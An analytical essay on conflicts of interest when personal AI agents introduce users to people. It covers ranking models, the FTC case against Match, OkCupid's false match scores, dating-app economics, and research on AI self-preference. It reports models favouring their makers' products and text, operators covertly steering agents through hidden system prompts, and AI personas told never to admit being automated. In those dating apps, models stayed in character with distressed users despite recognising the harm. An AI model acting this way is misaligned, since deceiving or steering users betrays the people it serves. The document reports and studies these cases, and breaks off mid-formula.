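# Conflicts of Interest When Personal AI Agents Introduce Users to People and Communities

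## How an agent that introduces people can have a conflict of interest

An introducing agent is an AI system that suggests or arranges contact between its user and other people or communities, such as a possible partner, a new employee, an investor or a local club. Its operator, the company that builds or runs it, decides what it optimises for. A conflict of interest arises when someone who should judge on the user's behalf stands to gain by not doing so, whether or not they act on that incentive.

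Companies already sell such services. Amata, an AI matchmaker in New York, coordinates about 2,000 first dates a month, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026). In other products, users' agents exchange information to find compatible friends, colleagues and partners. In *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026), Nicole Ellison, who studies online relationships at the University of Michigan, explains the appeal by saying that matchmaking is a form of labour and people like to outsource labour. Whoever does this work for users also makes many of the choices about whom they meet. Human matchmakers, recruiters and estate agents have long been in this position, and most of the measured evidence on conflicts of interest comes from them or from online shops.

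### The steps of an introduction

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city asks her agent to find her a climbing group and someone to practise Spanish with. The agent has to gather candidates, score them, decide how many to show and describe them. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, describes the gathering and scoring for online shopping. The agent queries several platforms and re-ranks the combined results using the user's stated goal and past behaviour across the platforms. Sun assumes that the agent works only for the user. If it doesn't, the operator's interests can influence every step, from gathering candidates to describing them.

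A conflict of interest can enter before the agent ranks any options. An agent that searches only the operator's own network, or only clubs that have signed a partnership, will never find a volunteer-run climbing club outside that pool, however good its scoring is. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026), an analysis of online platforms, attributes much of the platforms' power to this control over which participants can see each other.

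The agent then scores the options by distance, ability and free evenings, and the operator can add its own gain to the score, either in code or by a plain instruction. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses such an instruction, in which a company uses the system prompt (text that the model reads before the user's request) to tell the agent to favour certain sellers even when others are cheaper. If the company keeps the instruction secret, the user sees only the result.

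A page of search results might list twenty climbing groups, while an assistant may name one. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect ranking position to matter more when a reply contains only one or two options. They also warn that users will find it hard to tell commercial influence from advice when both come in the same voice. Wording alone can also influence which group a user chooses. "A relaxed group with many newcomers" and "a small club without a website" may both be accurate descriptions, but most people new to a city would pick the relaxed group.

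A conflict of interest can also affect which candidates the agent leaves out. The agent may have access to the user's email and be able to infer that a colleague two desks away grew up in Bogotá. Introducing them would earn the operator nothing, and if the agent never mentions the colleague, the user has no reason to suspect an omission.

### What the operator can gain

The most familiar source of conflict is payment by the person or community to whom the agent introduces its user. A climbing gym, for example, might pay for a more prominent position (sponsored placement) or agree to pay a fee only if the user joins (a success fee).

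An operator's interest in retention, the share of users who keep using or paying for a service, can conflict with its users' interests. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of recommender systems that serve several parties at once, describes this conflict for the owners of dating and job sites, who want repeat customers even though the best outcome for each customer is to find a match at once and never come back. The conflict is probably weaker for a general assistant than for a dating app, because a user who has found a climbing group still needs help with her calendar. But it returns if the operator earns money from the hours she spends chatting with the agent, since time with new friends leaves less time for the agent.

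An operator may also own one of the services its agent can recommend. If it runs a language-exchange service, sending a user there instead of to a better one is self-preferencing. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) analyses an adviser that shares an owner with one of two competing sellers. It cites the €2.42 billion fine that the European Commission imposed on Google in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping site. A partial investment creates a weaker form of the same incentive. An operator that owns a tenth of a gym chain gains when its agent sends users there, and one with a venture fund gains when its agent sends good engineers to the fund's portfolio companies. Nobody pays for individual introductions in these cases, so a list of payments would not reveal the interest.

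A user's data is also valuable to the agent's operator. Sun points out that an agent working across platforms holds a fuller profile of its user than any one platform does. Introductions add to that profile by showing whom she likes and whom she ignores. The operator may therefore gain more by introducing her to a language partner who chats with her in its own app than to a group that organises itself on a noticeboard.

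The remaining source is training, where a model can acquire a tendency to favour itself or its maker without any decision by the operator. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI names beside each. When GPT-4o was used through OpenAI's programming interface, without being told which model it was, its answers favoured GPT over Gemini in 53% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. The figure rose to 94% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1% when they told it that it was Gemini. Across eight models, the preference extended to the companies behind them and their chief executives. It also appeared when models assessed job candidates with some link to the model's assigned identity.

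The direction of the effect varies. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged an AI company and estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, its maker.

Evidence from hiring is closer to the case of introductions. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between the human and AI versions. Most models preferred their own text even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written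 résumés. The models were of the GPT-4o generation and the evaluator screened applicants for an employer, so the percentages may not hold for a current personal agent. But the same bias could affect introductions, because an agent looking for a Spanish partner also reads self-descriptions, some of which AI will have written.

### A model of the ranking

A short formula captures most of these cases:

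score = u + λb

The agent scores each candidate as u + λb, where u is the candidate's value to the user, b is the benefit to the operator if the introduction goes ahead, and λ, the operator weight, is how much the operator's benefit counts relative to the user's. Candidate A is the volunteer climbing club, with u = 10 and b = 0. Candidate B is a group at a commercial gym that pays for new members, with u = 8 and b = 5. A scores 10 whatever λ is, and B scores 8 + 5λ, so the two tie at λ = 0.4. Above that, the agent ranks B first, and a user who follows the suggestion gets 2 less value than they would from A. At λ = 0.3, B scores 9.5 and A still ranks first, so the operator's benefit raises B's score but doesn't change the agent's suggestion.

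Self-interested steering is the difference between the agent's actual ranking and the one it would have produced with λ = 0, given the same knowledge of the user. The comparison has to cover every step of the introduction, because an agent that drops the volunteer club from the pool because the club pays nothing is still steering, even if it scores the rest fairly.

The benefit b can be negative. Suppose an excellent Spanish partner has u = 10 but b = −6, because the user would probably cancel her subscription, while a mediocre partner has u = 8 and b = 0. The mediocre partner ranks first once λ exceeds one third.

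What changes the order is the difference in b between candidates. If every candidate were worth the same to the operator, the ranking would be the same at any λ. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, derived a similar result for advisers who earn commissions from two sellers. Let q be the probability, in the adviser's judgement, that product A suits the customer better than product B. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

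q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

where f_A and f_B are the commissions and w measures how much the adviser cares about a suitable choice, whether from fear of fines, concern for reputation or professional ethics. With equal commissions the cutoff is one half and the customer gets the likelier fit. If A pays 4 more and w is 10, the cutoff drops to 0.3, and the adviser will recommend A to some customers for whom B is more than twice as likely to be right. A small w has the same effect as a large λ.

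In one model of advisers who receive commissions, two equally efficient sellers pay equal commissions, and this competition keeps the advice balanced. Introductions lack this safeguard when some of the options don't pay. A gym can match another gym's fee, but a volunteer club or a retired teacher who would enjoy some conversation won't offer one.

Designers of commercial recommenders already work with formulas of this kind. *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2017) argued for counting the platform's own utility alongside that of buyers and sellers. *Beyond Personalization* describes a ranking objective for sites that earn commissions on sales such as hotel bookings. The objective adds together relevance, price and the commission rate. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, covers other methods that instead multiply the chance of a purchase by its profit.

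Simulations give some idea of what users lose when a recommender has a conflict of interest. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) varied a recommender's goal from consumer utility alone to sellers' revenue alone. Consumer utility fell from 0.65 to 0.43 when the two goals had equal weight, and to 0.37 when only revenue counted, so about four fifths of the loss had occurred by equal weighting. Prices more than doubled between the two extremes as sellers adapted. These figures should not be applied to introductions, because a person being introduced, such as a language partner, sets no price.

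*Beyond Personalization* reports a simulation that used film ratings and invented profits. Moving profitable films up the list raised profit per user from about $2 to more than $3, even though the system promoted only films with a predicted rating above 4.5 out of 5. An operator can evidently earn a good deal by choosing among nearly equal options, and the user loses little each time. When the simulated users could refuse poor suggestions, promoting films with lower predicted ratings made profit fall again. Refusals therefore limit λ, provided that users can recognise a poor suggestion.

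Steering can even benefit the user. De Cornière and Taylor show that a favoured seller sometimes has more reason to invest in quality, and that the improvement can outweigh the harm from worse matches. For example, a gym with a steady flow of newcomers might hire a better coach. It is hard to see how a Spanish speaker who lives down the road would make a similar investment.

### How introductions differ from products

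A poor suggestion is much harder to recognise when the agent recommends people rather than products. A buyer can return headphones that hurt within a week. A user who joins a climbing group may need months to find out whether she will make friends there, and if she doesn't, she may blame herself or the city instead of the agent. A shopper can also read reviews of rival products, but the user never learns about the people the agent passed over, such as someone who would have made a good language partner.

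The person being introduced also has interests and must agree to the introduction. The Spanish speaker may want help with English in return, or may not want strangers' agents writing to him at all. For *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues surveyed 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love about agents that would message matches for them. They found that 40.7% were more willing to send an agent than to deal with someone else's, and only 2.1% were less willing. They estimate that only 4% to 13% of random pairings on the platform would combine a sender willing to use an agent with a receiver willing to engage with it. The respondents were volunteers who answered a prompt in the app, and their behaviour could differ from their stated attitudes.

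The term u in the formula is incomplete because it counts the value to the user but not to the other person. An agent with λ = 0 could therefore still be a nuisance to everyone it contacts. If one operator's agent acts for both people, which is called dual agency, it has to trade off one client's interests against the other's even when no outside money is involved.

Recommending popular people is harder than recommending popular books, because people have limited time. A patient native speaker with one free evening cannot take on forty language partners. *Beyond Personalization* advises recommending such people only when the system is highly confident that they will reciprocate. An agent that follows this advice will sometimes hold back the candidate a user would have liked best, and to an outside observer this may look the same as steering caused by a conflict of interest.

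### Conflicts, harms and honest mistakes

Medicine has dealt with these distinctions for longer. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. This definition is practical because outsiders can rarely establish motives, many close decisions have plausible reasons on each side, and even competent judges may be unable to assess a decision until the damage is done. The same problems arise with introductions. The operator with λ = 0.3 has a conflict because of its position, though it has done the climber no harm. A claim that it steered anyone would need separate evidence.

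Bad introductions also happen without a conflict of interest. Sun gives the example of a user who asks for "a reliable laptop for work" and gets the cheapest machine with decent reviews, because the agent optimised a stand-in for what the user wanted. An agent might likewise introduce someone to the nearest fluent Spanish speaker when she was hoping to make a friend her own age. Small errors about people can also lead to poor matches. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports a theoretical model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a match but represent their owners slightly wrongly. In the model, when compatibility depends on enough traits, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their clones.

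Training data can also bias a ranking, even if no operator gains from it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models recommended well-known brands almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but the effect vanished once the products differed in quality. A large club with years of online coverage might have the same advantage over a new one that has posted little about itself.

Setting λ to 0, so that the operator's benefit counts for nothing, separates most of these cases. It would remove the effect of a hidden commission, but not a mistaken reading of the request or a habit of naming famous clubs. A model's trained preference for its maker's services is harder to classify, because it moves the ranking in the operator's favour although nobody chose a value of λ. If the model favours those services because of who makes them, regardless of what the user needs, it is reasonable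 to count the preference as steering without intent. The most awkward case is an operator that discovers an honest error and leaves it in place because it is profitable. The operator's benefit then affects the ranking through the decision not to fix the error, even though the software gives that benefit no weight.

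## Match.com and OkCupid: introductions shaped to sell subscriptions

A dating company that earns its money from subscriptions can have a conflict of interest even when nobody pays it to recommend anyone. It gains whenever a free user believes that someone worth meeting has written to her, and it often knows more than she does about the sender. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sued Match Group over this in September 2019. At the time, Match Group ran about 45 dating services, including Tinder, OkCupid and Match.com, and held roughly a quarter of the online dating market.

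### Notices from flagged accounts

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Match.com let anyone create a free profile but didn't let free users read personal messages or see who had liked them. According to the complaint, when another member wrote to a free user, Match.com automatically emailed her that she had caught his eye and asked, "Could he be the one?" She had to subscribe to open the message. Some of the emails included a 25% discount.

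Many of these admirers were fraudsters. Romance scammers pose as suitors, win someone's trust and then ask for money. Victims reported losses of about $884 million to the FTC and the FBI between 2015 and 2017. The FTC alleged that as many as 25% to 30% of the members who registered on Match.com each day were there to run romance or other scams. In some months between 2013 and 2016, more than half of the first instant messages and "favorites" that users received came from accounts that Match had identified as likely frauds.

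The central allegation is that when Match's screening flagged an account, the company withheld that account's emails from paying subscribers until it finished a fraud review, but let emails to free users through, along with the notices. A free user who subscribed before the review ended could read the scammer's message. One who subscribed later learned only that the profile was "unavailable", and if she complained, Match replied that the member might have hidden it temporarily.

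According to the FTC, between June 2016 and early May 2018 Match sent free users about 4 million messages that it would have withheld from subscribers. About 2.25 million people received them, and more than 250,000, or one in nine, subscribed within 24 hours. Match's own analysis of roughly the same period found 499,691 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of a notice advertising a fraudulent contact. These figures don't show how many sales the notices caused. Some of the buyers would have subscribed that day anyway, and some may also have heard from a genuine admirer during those 24 hours. Match could have measured the effect by withholding the notices from a random group of users, but the FTC's complaint contains no such comparison.

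Match's different treatment of free and paying users is better evidence of steering. The same flagged account could write to both, and the main difference was that one recipient had already paid. In the formula u + λb, the contact was equally worthless to both users (u), but only the free user's interest could bring Match a new subscription (b).

The notice urged a free user to subscribe, which would let her read the scammer's message. This weakens the possible innocent explanation that she was at little risk while she couldn't read it. False alarms don't explain much either, since Match later confirmed that about 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it had withheld were fraudulent. Match disputed the FTC's account, and MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com* quotes a spokesperson who accused the agency of misrepresenting internal emails and using "cherry-picked data".

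### Why the court dismissed the claims about fraudsters

The lawsuit had five counts. The first two concerned the notices and the exposure of new subscribers to fraud, and the others concerned a guarantee, locked accounts and cancellation. On 24 March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the first two with prejudice, so the FTC could not refile them, and let the rest proceed (order in the court docket on PacerMonitor). That August he dismissed the same two claims against a Match subsidiary that the FTC had added to the case (Mealey's, *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match*, 2022).

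He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided. He considered the fraudster's message the harmful material and the automatic email a neutral tool for passing it on. He read the complaint as an attack on how Match screened its members' messages, which is a publisher's traditional work. He therefore never decided whether the notices had misled anyone. *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* (2022), a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the opinion at length.

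The agency had argued that it was challenging Match's own advertisements. That argument has some force, because Match itself wrote "Could he be the one?" Goldman called the ruling a "rare and surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC. He later noted that in May 2024 an Ohio appeals court, in *Jones v. Russell*, had denied Match Group Section 230 protection for its own marketing claims.

Two of the judge's reasons would be harder to apply to an AI agent that introduces people. He stressed that any message from one member to another triggered a notice, and that the FTC had not accused Match of inventing accounts or of deliberately advertising only the flagged ones. An agent that chooses which admirers to mention, and describes them in its own words, does much more than relay messages. Courts might still protect its operator, but they would need a different argument.

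### What the 2025 settlement covered

Match and the FTC settled the remaining claims on 9 June 2025, the day the trial was due to start, according to *Match Group Settles FTC's Fake-Unsubscribe Suit* (Brewer, 2025). Four weeks earlier, Match had asked the judge to keep evidence about the dismissed claims out of the trial.

Under the FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Match agreed to pay $14 million and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Match must state the conditions of its guarantee clearly and offer a simple way to cancel, and it may no longer lock customers who dispute a charge out of services they have paid for. The order applies to 14 services, including Match.com, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish, but not to Tinder or Hinge. It does not restrict how Match announces interest from other members or when it releases messages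 from suspected frauds. Match told The Texas Lawbook that the claims were moot because the practices had ended years earlier or the agency had mischaracterised them.

The guarantee deserves a closer look, because on paper it reduced the conflict of interest. Match promised a free six months to anyone who bought a six-month subscription and didn't "meet someone special", so it would bear part of the cost of failed introductions. But a customer had to get a photo approved within seven days, write to five different subscribers every month and claim the extension on a particular page during the last week. Between 2013 and 2016 customers bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with the guarantee and received 32,438 free extensions, or about 1.3%. Match billed nearly 1 million of the buyers for a second six months. Some of those who never claimed had presumably met someone. Still, a promise that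 costs the operator so little gives it hardly any reason to introduce people better. (Whether dating services profit from keeping users single is a separate question.)

### OkCupid's false match scores

OkCupid, which belongs to the same group as Match.com, calculates a "match percentage" for each pair of users and has experimented with showing them false ones. Its co-founder Christian Rudder wanted to know whether high scores led to good conversations because the algorithm worked or because users believed it. Rudder (2014) explained in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that OkCupid showed a score of 90% to pairs whose true score was 30%. It also told well-matched pairs that they were a bad match.

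Users who saw the false 90% sent more first messages. They were also more likely to exchange four messages, OkCupid's internal threshold for a real conversation. They exchanged contact details more often too, though those data were noisier. Pairs did best when both the displayed score and the actual score were high. When only one was high, Rudder concluded, the "mere myth of compatibility" worked as well as the truth.

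Exchanging four messages doesn't mean two people will form a relationship. One reader commented under the post that she had exchanged that many with matches above 90%, but felt no connection when they met. The experiment may therefore show how long people give a recommendation the benefit of the doubt, but not much about whether they come to like each other. An operator that earns money from activity on its site still benefits from the messages they exchange in the meantime.

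In the film simulation described earlier, users limited the operator's profit by refusing poor suggestions. This safeguard was weaker on OkCupid, where users often went along with poor suggestions because the site had told them they were good. The reverse test points to a loss that is even harder to notice, since a user who sees a low score beside a suitable person will probably never write to that person.

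Rudder argued in defence that every website experiments on its users, that nobody has a blueprint for a dating site, and that companies use experiments to separate good ideas from bad ones. OkCupid gave the users their correct scores afterwards. The Prindle Institute objected in *Social Media Experiments* that OkCupid had neither asked for nor received informed consent, although its terms allowed it to use people's data. The objection is strongest for this test because OkCupid gave users false information when it showed 30% matches a score of 90%. When it once hid every photo on the site for seven hours, it only withheld information.

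Rudder described a test of the algorithm, and nothing in his account suggests that OkCupid inflated scores to raise revenue. But the test shows how much an operator could achieve by steering users. An AI agent would usually give reasons for a suggestion instead of a percentage. Those reasons might persuade people more than a number does, or they might give people something to check.

### Paying to be seen

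Dating services also sell visibility. Every Match.com bundle includes a highlighted profile, according to a price list reproduced in the FTC's complaint. Other apps sell visibility separately. Tinder's Boost and Bumble's Spotlight move a buyer's profile towards the front of other people's queues for a short time, while a Super Like on Tinder or a rose on Hinge makes one expression of interest stand out. All of these are sponsored placements in which the advertiser is a person. The buyer and everyone who sees the profile are customers of the app, so the app is a dual agent that collects an extra fee from one side.

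The buyer gets other people's attention, which is limited. Suppose 100 people open an app one evening and each looks at 20 profiles from a pool of 100. That makes 2,000 views, an average of 20 per profile. If one person buys a boost that shows their profile to everybody, they get 100 views and the other 99 drop to about 19 each, a loss none of them would notice. If 20 people buy boosts, they take all 2,000 views and the remaining 80 get none. If everyone buys one, each profile is back at 20 views and only the operator has gained. The example exaggerates, because a real boost doesn't reach every user, but it shows why boosts become harder to do without as more people buy them.

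Viewers are also worse off if the boosted profiles suit them less well than the ones they displaced, and they may not know this has happened. Recipients can see a Super Like or a rose, but a boosted profile ordinarily looks like any other, so a viewer may well assume that the app put it near the top because it was a good match. OkCupid's experiment suggests that this assumption affects whom people write to and how long they keep talking. A label would correct the assumption, but few buyers would welcome one, since showing that they paid for attention could put people off. The operator would then sell fewer boosts.

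There is a serious argument on the other side. When a like costs nothing, people can send one to almost everyone, and the recipient learns very little from it. A price changes that. Let c be the cost of a signal, p the chance that it gets a reply and v what a reply is worth to the sender. The sender will pay only if

p × v > c

If a signal costs $3 and has a 10% chance of getting a reply, only someone who values a reply at more than $30 will send it. A popular recipient could reasonably save a lot of time by reading those messages first. The payment helps the recipient because it carries information the app could not get any other way.

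This works only if the recipient sees that the sender paid, which rules out a silent boost. A silent boost could at most help indirectly, if the people who buy boosts are also more active and more likely to reply. The price must also matter about equally to every sender. Three dollars means less to a rich sender than to a poor one, and it is a trivial business expense for a romance scammer who hopes to take thousands. If users instead got a few free signals and could not buy more, rich and poor senders would both have to choose carefully, but the operator would earn nothing from the signals.

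An operator could test the benefit by applying purchased boosts at random and comparing how often the viewers in each group go on to meet someone. Clicks on the boosted profile would be a poor measure, since more people see it. A paid place matters even more when an AI agent suggests only one person at a time. (Sponsored answers from chatbots raise the same problem for products.)

### Dating apps filled with AI profiles

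Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that invented admirers for its users, which the FTC did not accuse Match of doing. The studio used Anthropic's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to write as the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent or received about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 90 for each user. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) reports that the apps targeted users in the United States.

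About three in four profiles in the feed were AI. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio had recruited and paid for each message, call and follow. Users had no way to tell the two apart. To make the app seem genuine, the paid workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which the AI personas couldn't do. They replied to messages by tapping one of three replies generated by a smaller model from another company.

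Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users bought coins to refill. Every extra exchange with a persona therefore brought the studio closer to a sale, but none could lead to a date with the person in the profile. The software also invented likes and visitors, much like the "someone is interested" notices on Match.com, except that here there was often no sender. In the formula's terms, the personas' u as potential partners was zero, and the studio ranked and wrote for b alone. This is fraud, and treating it as typical of dating apps would be misleading, but it shows how cheaply an operator can now invent people to introduce.

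The studio instructed the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including in conversations with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but the model stayed in character. Anthropic attributes this partly to the limited information in each conversation. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and no single conversation included the coins or the claim that everyone was human. The apps were also hard for app stores to catch, because the studio varied their code to defeat similarity checks and could hide its outside payment pages during review. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies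 whose models the studio had used.

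## Whether dating apps gain by keeping users single

Critics of dating apps often say that a subscription service loses two customers with every good match. In *Tinder, Other Match Dating Apps Encourage Compulsive Use, Lawsuit Claims*, Stempel (2024) writes that if the apps work, many people will probably stop using them, and the companies will earn less. But people also leave dating apps because they have met nobody. Whether an operator gains by keeping its users single depends on whether it loses more money when users leave because they found a partner or because they didn't.

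### What a departing user costs

Suppose an app charges $30 a month and 5% of its subscribers leave each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and pays $600. If 10% leave each month, the average stay falls to ten months and the app collects $300. In general,

revenue per user = p / e

where p is the monthly price and e the monthly exit rate. The formula ignores costs and assumes that the exit rate stays constant. A price of $30 is within the range that people pay. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed against Match Group, lists customers who paid $19.99 for a month of Tinder Gold, $59.99 for a quarter of Hinge and $24.99 for a single week of Tinder Platinum.

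Halving the exit rate doubles revenue, so an operator has a strong reason to keep people subscribed. It doesn't follow that worse matches are the way to do it. Let s be the share of subscribers who leave each month because they have found a partner (a couple who met on the app counts twice), and f the share who leave out of frustration:

revenue per user = p / (s + f)

With s = 2% and f = 3%, the app collects $600 as before. If better matching raises s to 3% and cuts f to 1%, total exits fall to 4% and revenue rises to $750, so the app earns more by finding more people partners, contrary to what the critics claim. If s rises to 3% but f falls only to 2.5%, total exits rise to 5.5% and revenue drops to about $545, and the critics are right that the app gains by keeping users single.

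Successful users can also bring in new ones. If each person who finds a partner leads n others to subscribe, revenue per original user, counting everyone who follows, is

p / (f + s(1 − n))

With s and f back at 2% and 3%, n = 0.5 raises revenue from $600 to $750. At n = 1, each happy customer brings in one replacement, so success costs the operator nothing. n is probably higher for a small app that spreads by word of mouth than for one that all single people have already heard of.

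An app that works better may also be able to charge more. At $40 a month, it still collects $600 if the exit rate rises to about 6.7%. A poor reputation has the opposite effect. Fortune (2025) reports that Spencer Rascoff, then Match Group's new chief executive, wrote in an open letter that its apps were falling short and didn't feel like places "to build real connections". The company's shares had lost nearly 70% of their value in five years. Share prices fall for many reasons, but in public at least, Rascoff treated disappointing introductions as a business problem. But reputation changes slowly, and a team that has to meet this quarter's revenue target may still prefer whatever delays the next cancellation.

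### Models in which worse matching pays

Economists have asked when a matchmaker would hold back good technology. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, found that giving matchmakers more pricing power can make matching less effective when consumers value the service highly. This is surprising, since such consumers should be willing to pay well for a quick match. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that a higher monthly fee increases the operator's gain from each extra month a user subscribes.

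Wu and colleagues also found that network effects usually favour less precise matching. A subscriber pays a fee and is a possible date for other subscribers, so the operator has two reasons to keep her. Even when matchmakers compete, they may all choose ineffective technology if consumers are patient.

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which competition is more useful to users. In game theory, the "price of anarchy" is the welfare that people lose when someone pursues their own interest instead of the common good. In the model, every possible couple has a compatibility score between 0 and 1. A fair matchmaker pairs people to maximise total compatibility, while a selfish one maximises the number of people who come back.

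The result depends on the assumption that nobody returns after a worthless match, because they give up on the site, or after a perfect one, because they no longer need it. Between these extremes, q(u), the probability that someone returns after a match of quality u, rises and then falls. If q(u) = u(1 − u), return is most likely at u = 0.5, so a selfish matchmaker would ideally give everyone a half-suitable partner. In the formula u + λb, the operator's benefit b is then greatest for mediocre introductions.

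Abeliuk and colleagues proved that selfish matching achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total, however many users the site has. For q(u) = u(1 − u), that fraction is about 18%. This is a worst-case bound, not an estimate for a typical site, but it does not rule out a loss of up to about 82% of the best possible total.

They then added a rival site. A user who wants to date again returns to the first site with probability u and otherwise goes to the rival. Users who go to the rival come back in any period with a small probability ε. With the same q, the match quality that is best for the selfish operator rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 when ε is 0.1, and to about 0.90 when ε is 0.01. As ε approaches zero, the best quality for the operator approaches a perfect match, because the operator loses every disappointed user for good.

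Real dating markets only partly fit this assumption. Someone who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still a Match Group customer. Users also have little way of knowing which rival app would introduce them to better partners.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested how people would respond in an experiment that used slot machines in place of partners. In each of ten rounds, a participant could keep their current machine (a relationship), ask for another (a return to the dating site), or stop and take six cents for every remaining round. One algorithm assigned machines to maximise the participants' total payoff. The other assigned them to maximise requests for a new machine, and learned from earlier choices which payoffs prompted those requests.

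The selfish algorithm produced at least 50% more requests, and participants earned less than they would have with randomly assigned machines. Where good machines were scarce, participants earned up to twice as much under the fair algorithm. Yet they were not noticeably more likely to quit under the selfish one. This is evidence against the idea that frustrated users will discipline an app, since f has to rise before poor matching hurts the app.

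In the market with the fewest good machines, people under the selfish algorithm earned on average exactly what they would have received for not playing. The researchers had not given the algorithm the amount of that alternative payment. It learned from participants' choices how little it could pay them while keeping them in the game. A dating app trained only to bring people back could similarly learn how little it can offer users before they leave, without anyone at the company deciding to withhold good partners. The experiment probably overstates how precisely an app could do this, because the algorithm had each machine's average payoff in advance, whereas an app can only estimate how well two strangers will get on. The people an app recommends can also reject the user, which the slot machines could not do.

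### A model in which delay does not pay

Wittbrodt (2026), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about operators. The model divides users into two types, high and low, by how desirable they are as partners. Users know their own type, but the platform doesn't. The platform offers a menu of options, each combining a price with a particular mix of people to meet. Users search, accept or reject the people they meet, and return to the platform when a match ends.

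Wittbrodt assumes that types are complementary, meaning that one match between two high types and one between two low types are together worth more than two mixed matches. If a high match is worth 10, a low match 4 and a mixed match 6, the first pair of matches is worth 14 and the second 12. Under a further condition described below, the platform earns most when everyone meets only their own type and every meeting leads to a match. It may shut out low types, but it doesn't gain by sending the users it serves to unsuitable people. This is true even when it charges users only while they are unmatched, when one would most expect it to keep them searching.

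Suppose someone would pay $300 in total to find a partner. An app that takes ten months can charge her $30 a month, while one that takes five can charge $60. The slower app collects no more in total, and probably less, because most people would pay extra to meet someone sooner. In Wittbrodt's model, mixing the types also forces the platform to lower the price of the expensive option, because the cheap option tempts high users more when it includes more high types.

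The example works only if users know how quickly each app will find them a partner. If they can't tell the fast app from the slow one, both can charge $30 a month, and the slow one collects twice as much. This is the assumption real apps are least likely to meet, because a subscriber who has met nobody after six months may have been unlucky rather than on a slow app.

The model also assumes that matches end at a fixed rate that the platform can't influence. The platform therefore can't pick partners who will suit someone only for a while before she returns to the platform, as the selfish matchmaker does in the model by Abeliuk and colleagues. This difference accounts for much of the disagreement between the two models.

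The further condition is that low types are willing to match with each other and don't hold out for someone better. Wittbrodt guarantees this by requiring

value of a low match > 2k / (1 + k) × value of a mixed match

where k grows with the number of chances people have to meet. At k = 0.25, a low match must be worth more than 40% of a mixed one. At k = 1 the condition can't hold, because a mixed match is always worth more than a low one. If users are not very impatient, k reaches 1 when they get about six chances to meet someone in the time that an average relationship lasts. For relationships lasting a year, that is one chance every two months, and an active user of a dating app has far more. The guarantee therefore probably doesn't cover dating apps. Without it, Wittbrodt gives examples in which the most profitable platform does mix the types, sometimes more than would be best for users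 and sometimes less.

The result also changes if the platform controls how often people meet as well as whom. It may then slow down the cheaper option so that users who could pay more choose the expensive one. Similarly, according to the complaint, Tinder limits users to 100 likes a day and Hinge to eight unless they subscribe. An operator could therefore have a reason to let some people search for longer even if they pay nothing, because their slow progress makes a subscription look worthwhile to others.

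### Ranking people by whether they will log in again

The models don't establish whether success or frustration drives more people away from a real app. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) used data from a Japanese dating platform with millions of registered users. They counted the matches that people active in February 2025 got that month, then checked whether those people logged in again in March. A match meant only that two people had liked each other's profiles. Men and women with few matches were both much more likely to leave, and the first few matches made the most difference.

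This suggests that frustration matters more than success among people with few matches, and that an operator would gain by helping them. It doesn't prove that matches keep people on the app, because someone who opens it every evening will tend to get more matches in February and is also more likely to still be using it in March.

Recommenders for dating sites usually try to maximise the total number of matches, which gives many to popular people and few to everyone else. Kishimoto and colleagues proposed maximising retention instead, with an algorithm called MRet. It first estimates R(x, m), the probability that user x will return after m matches. For a single suggestion of y to x, the quantity to maximise is

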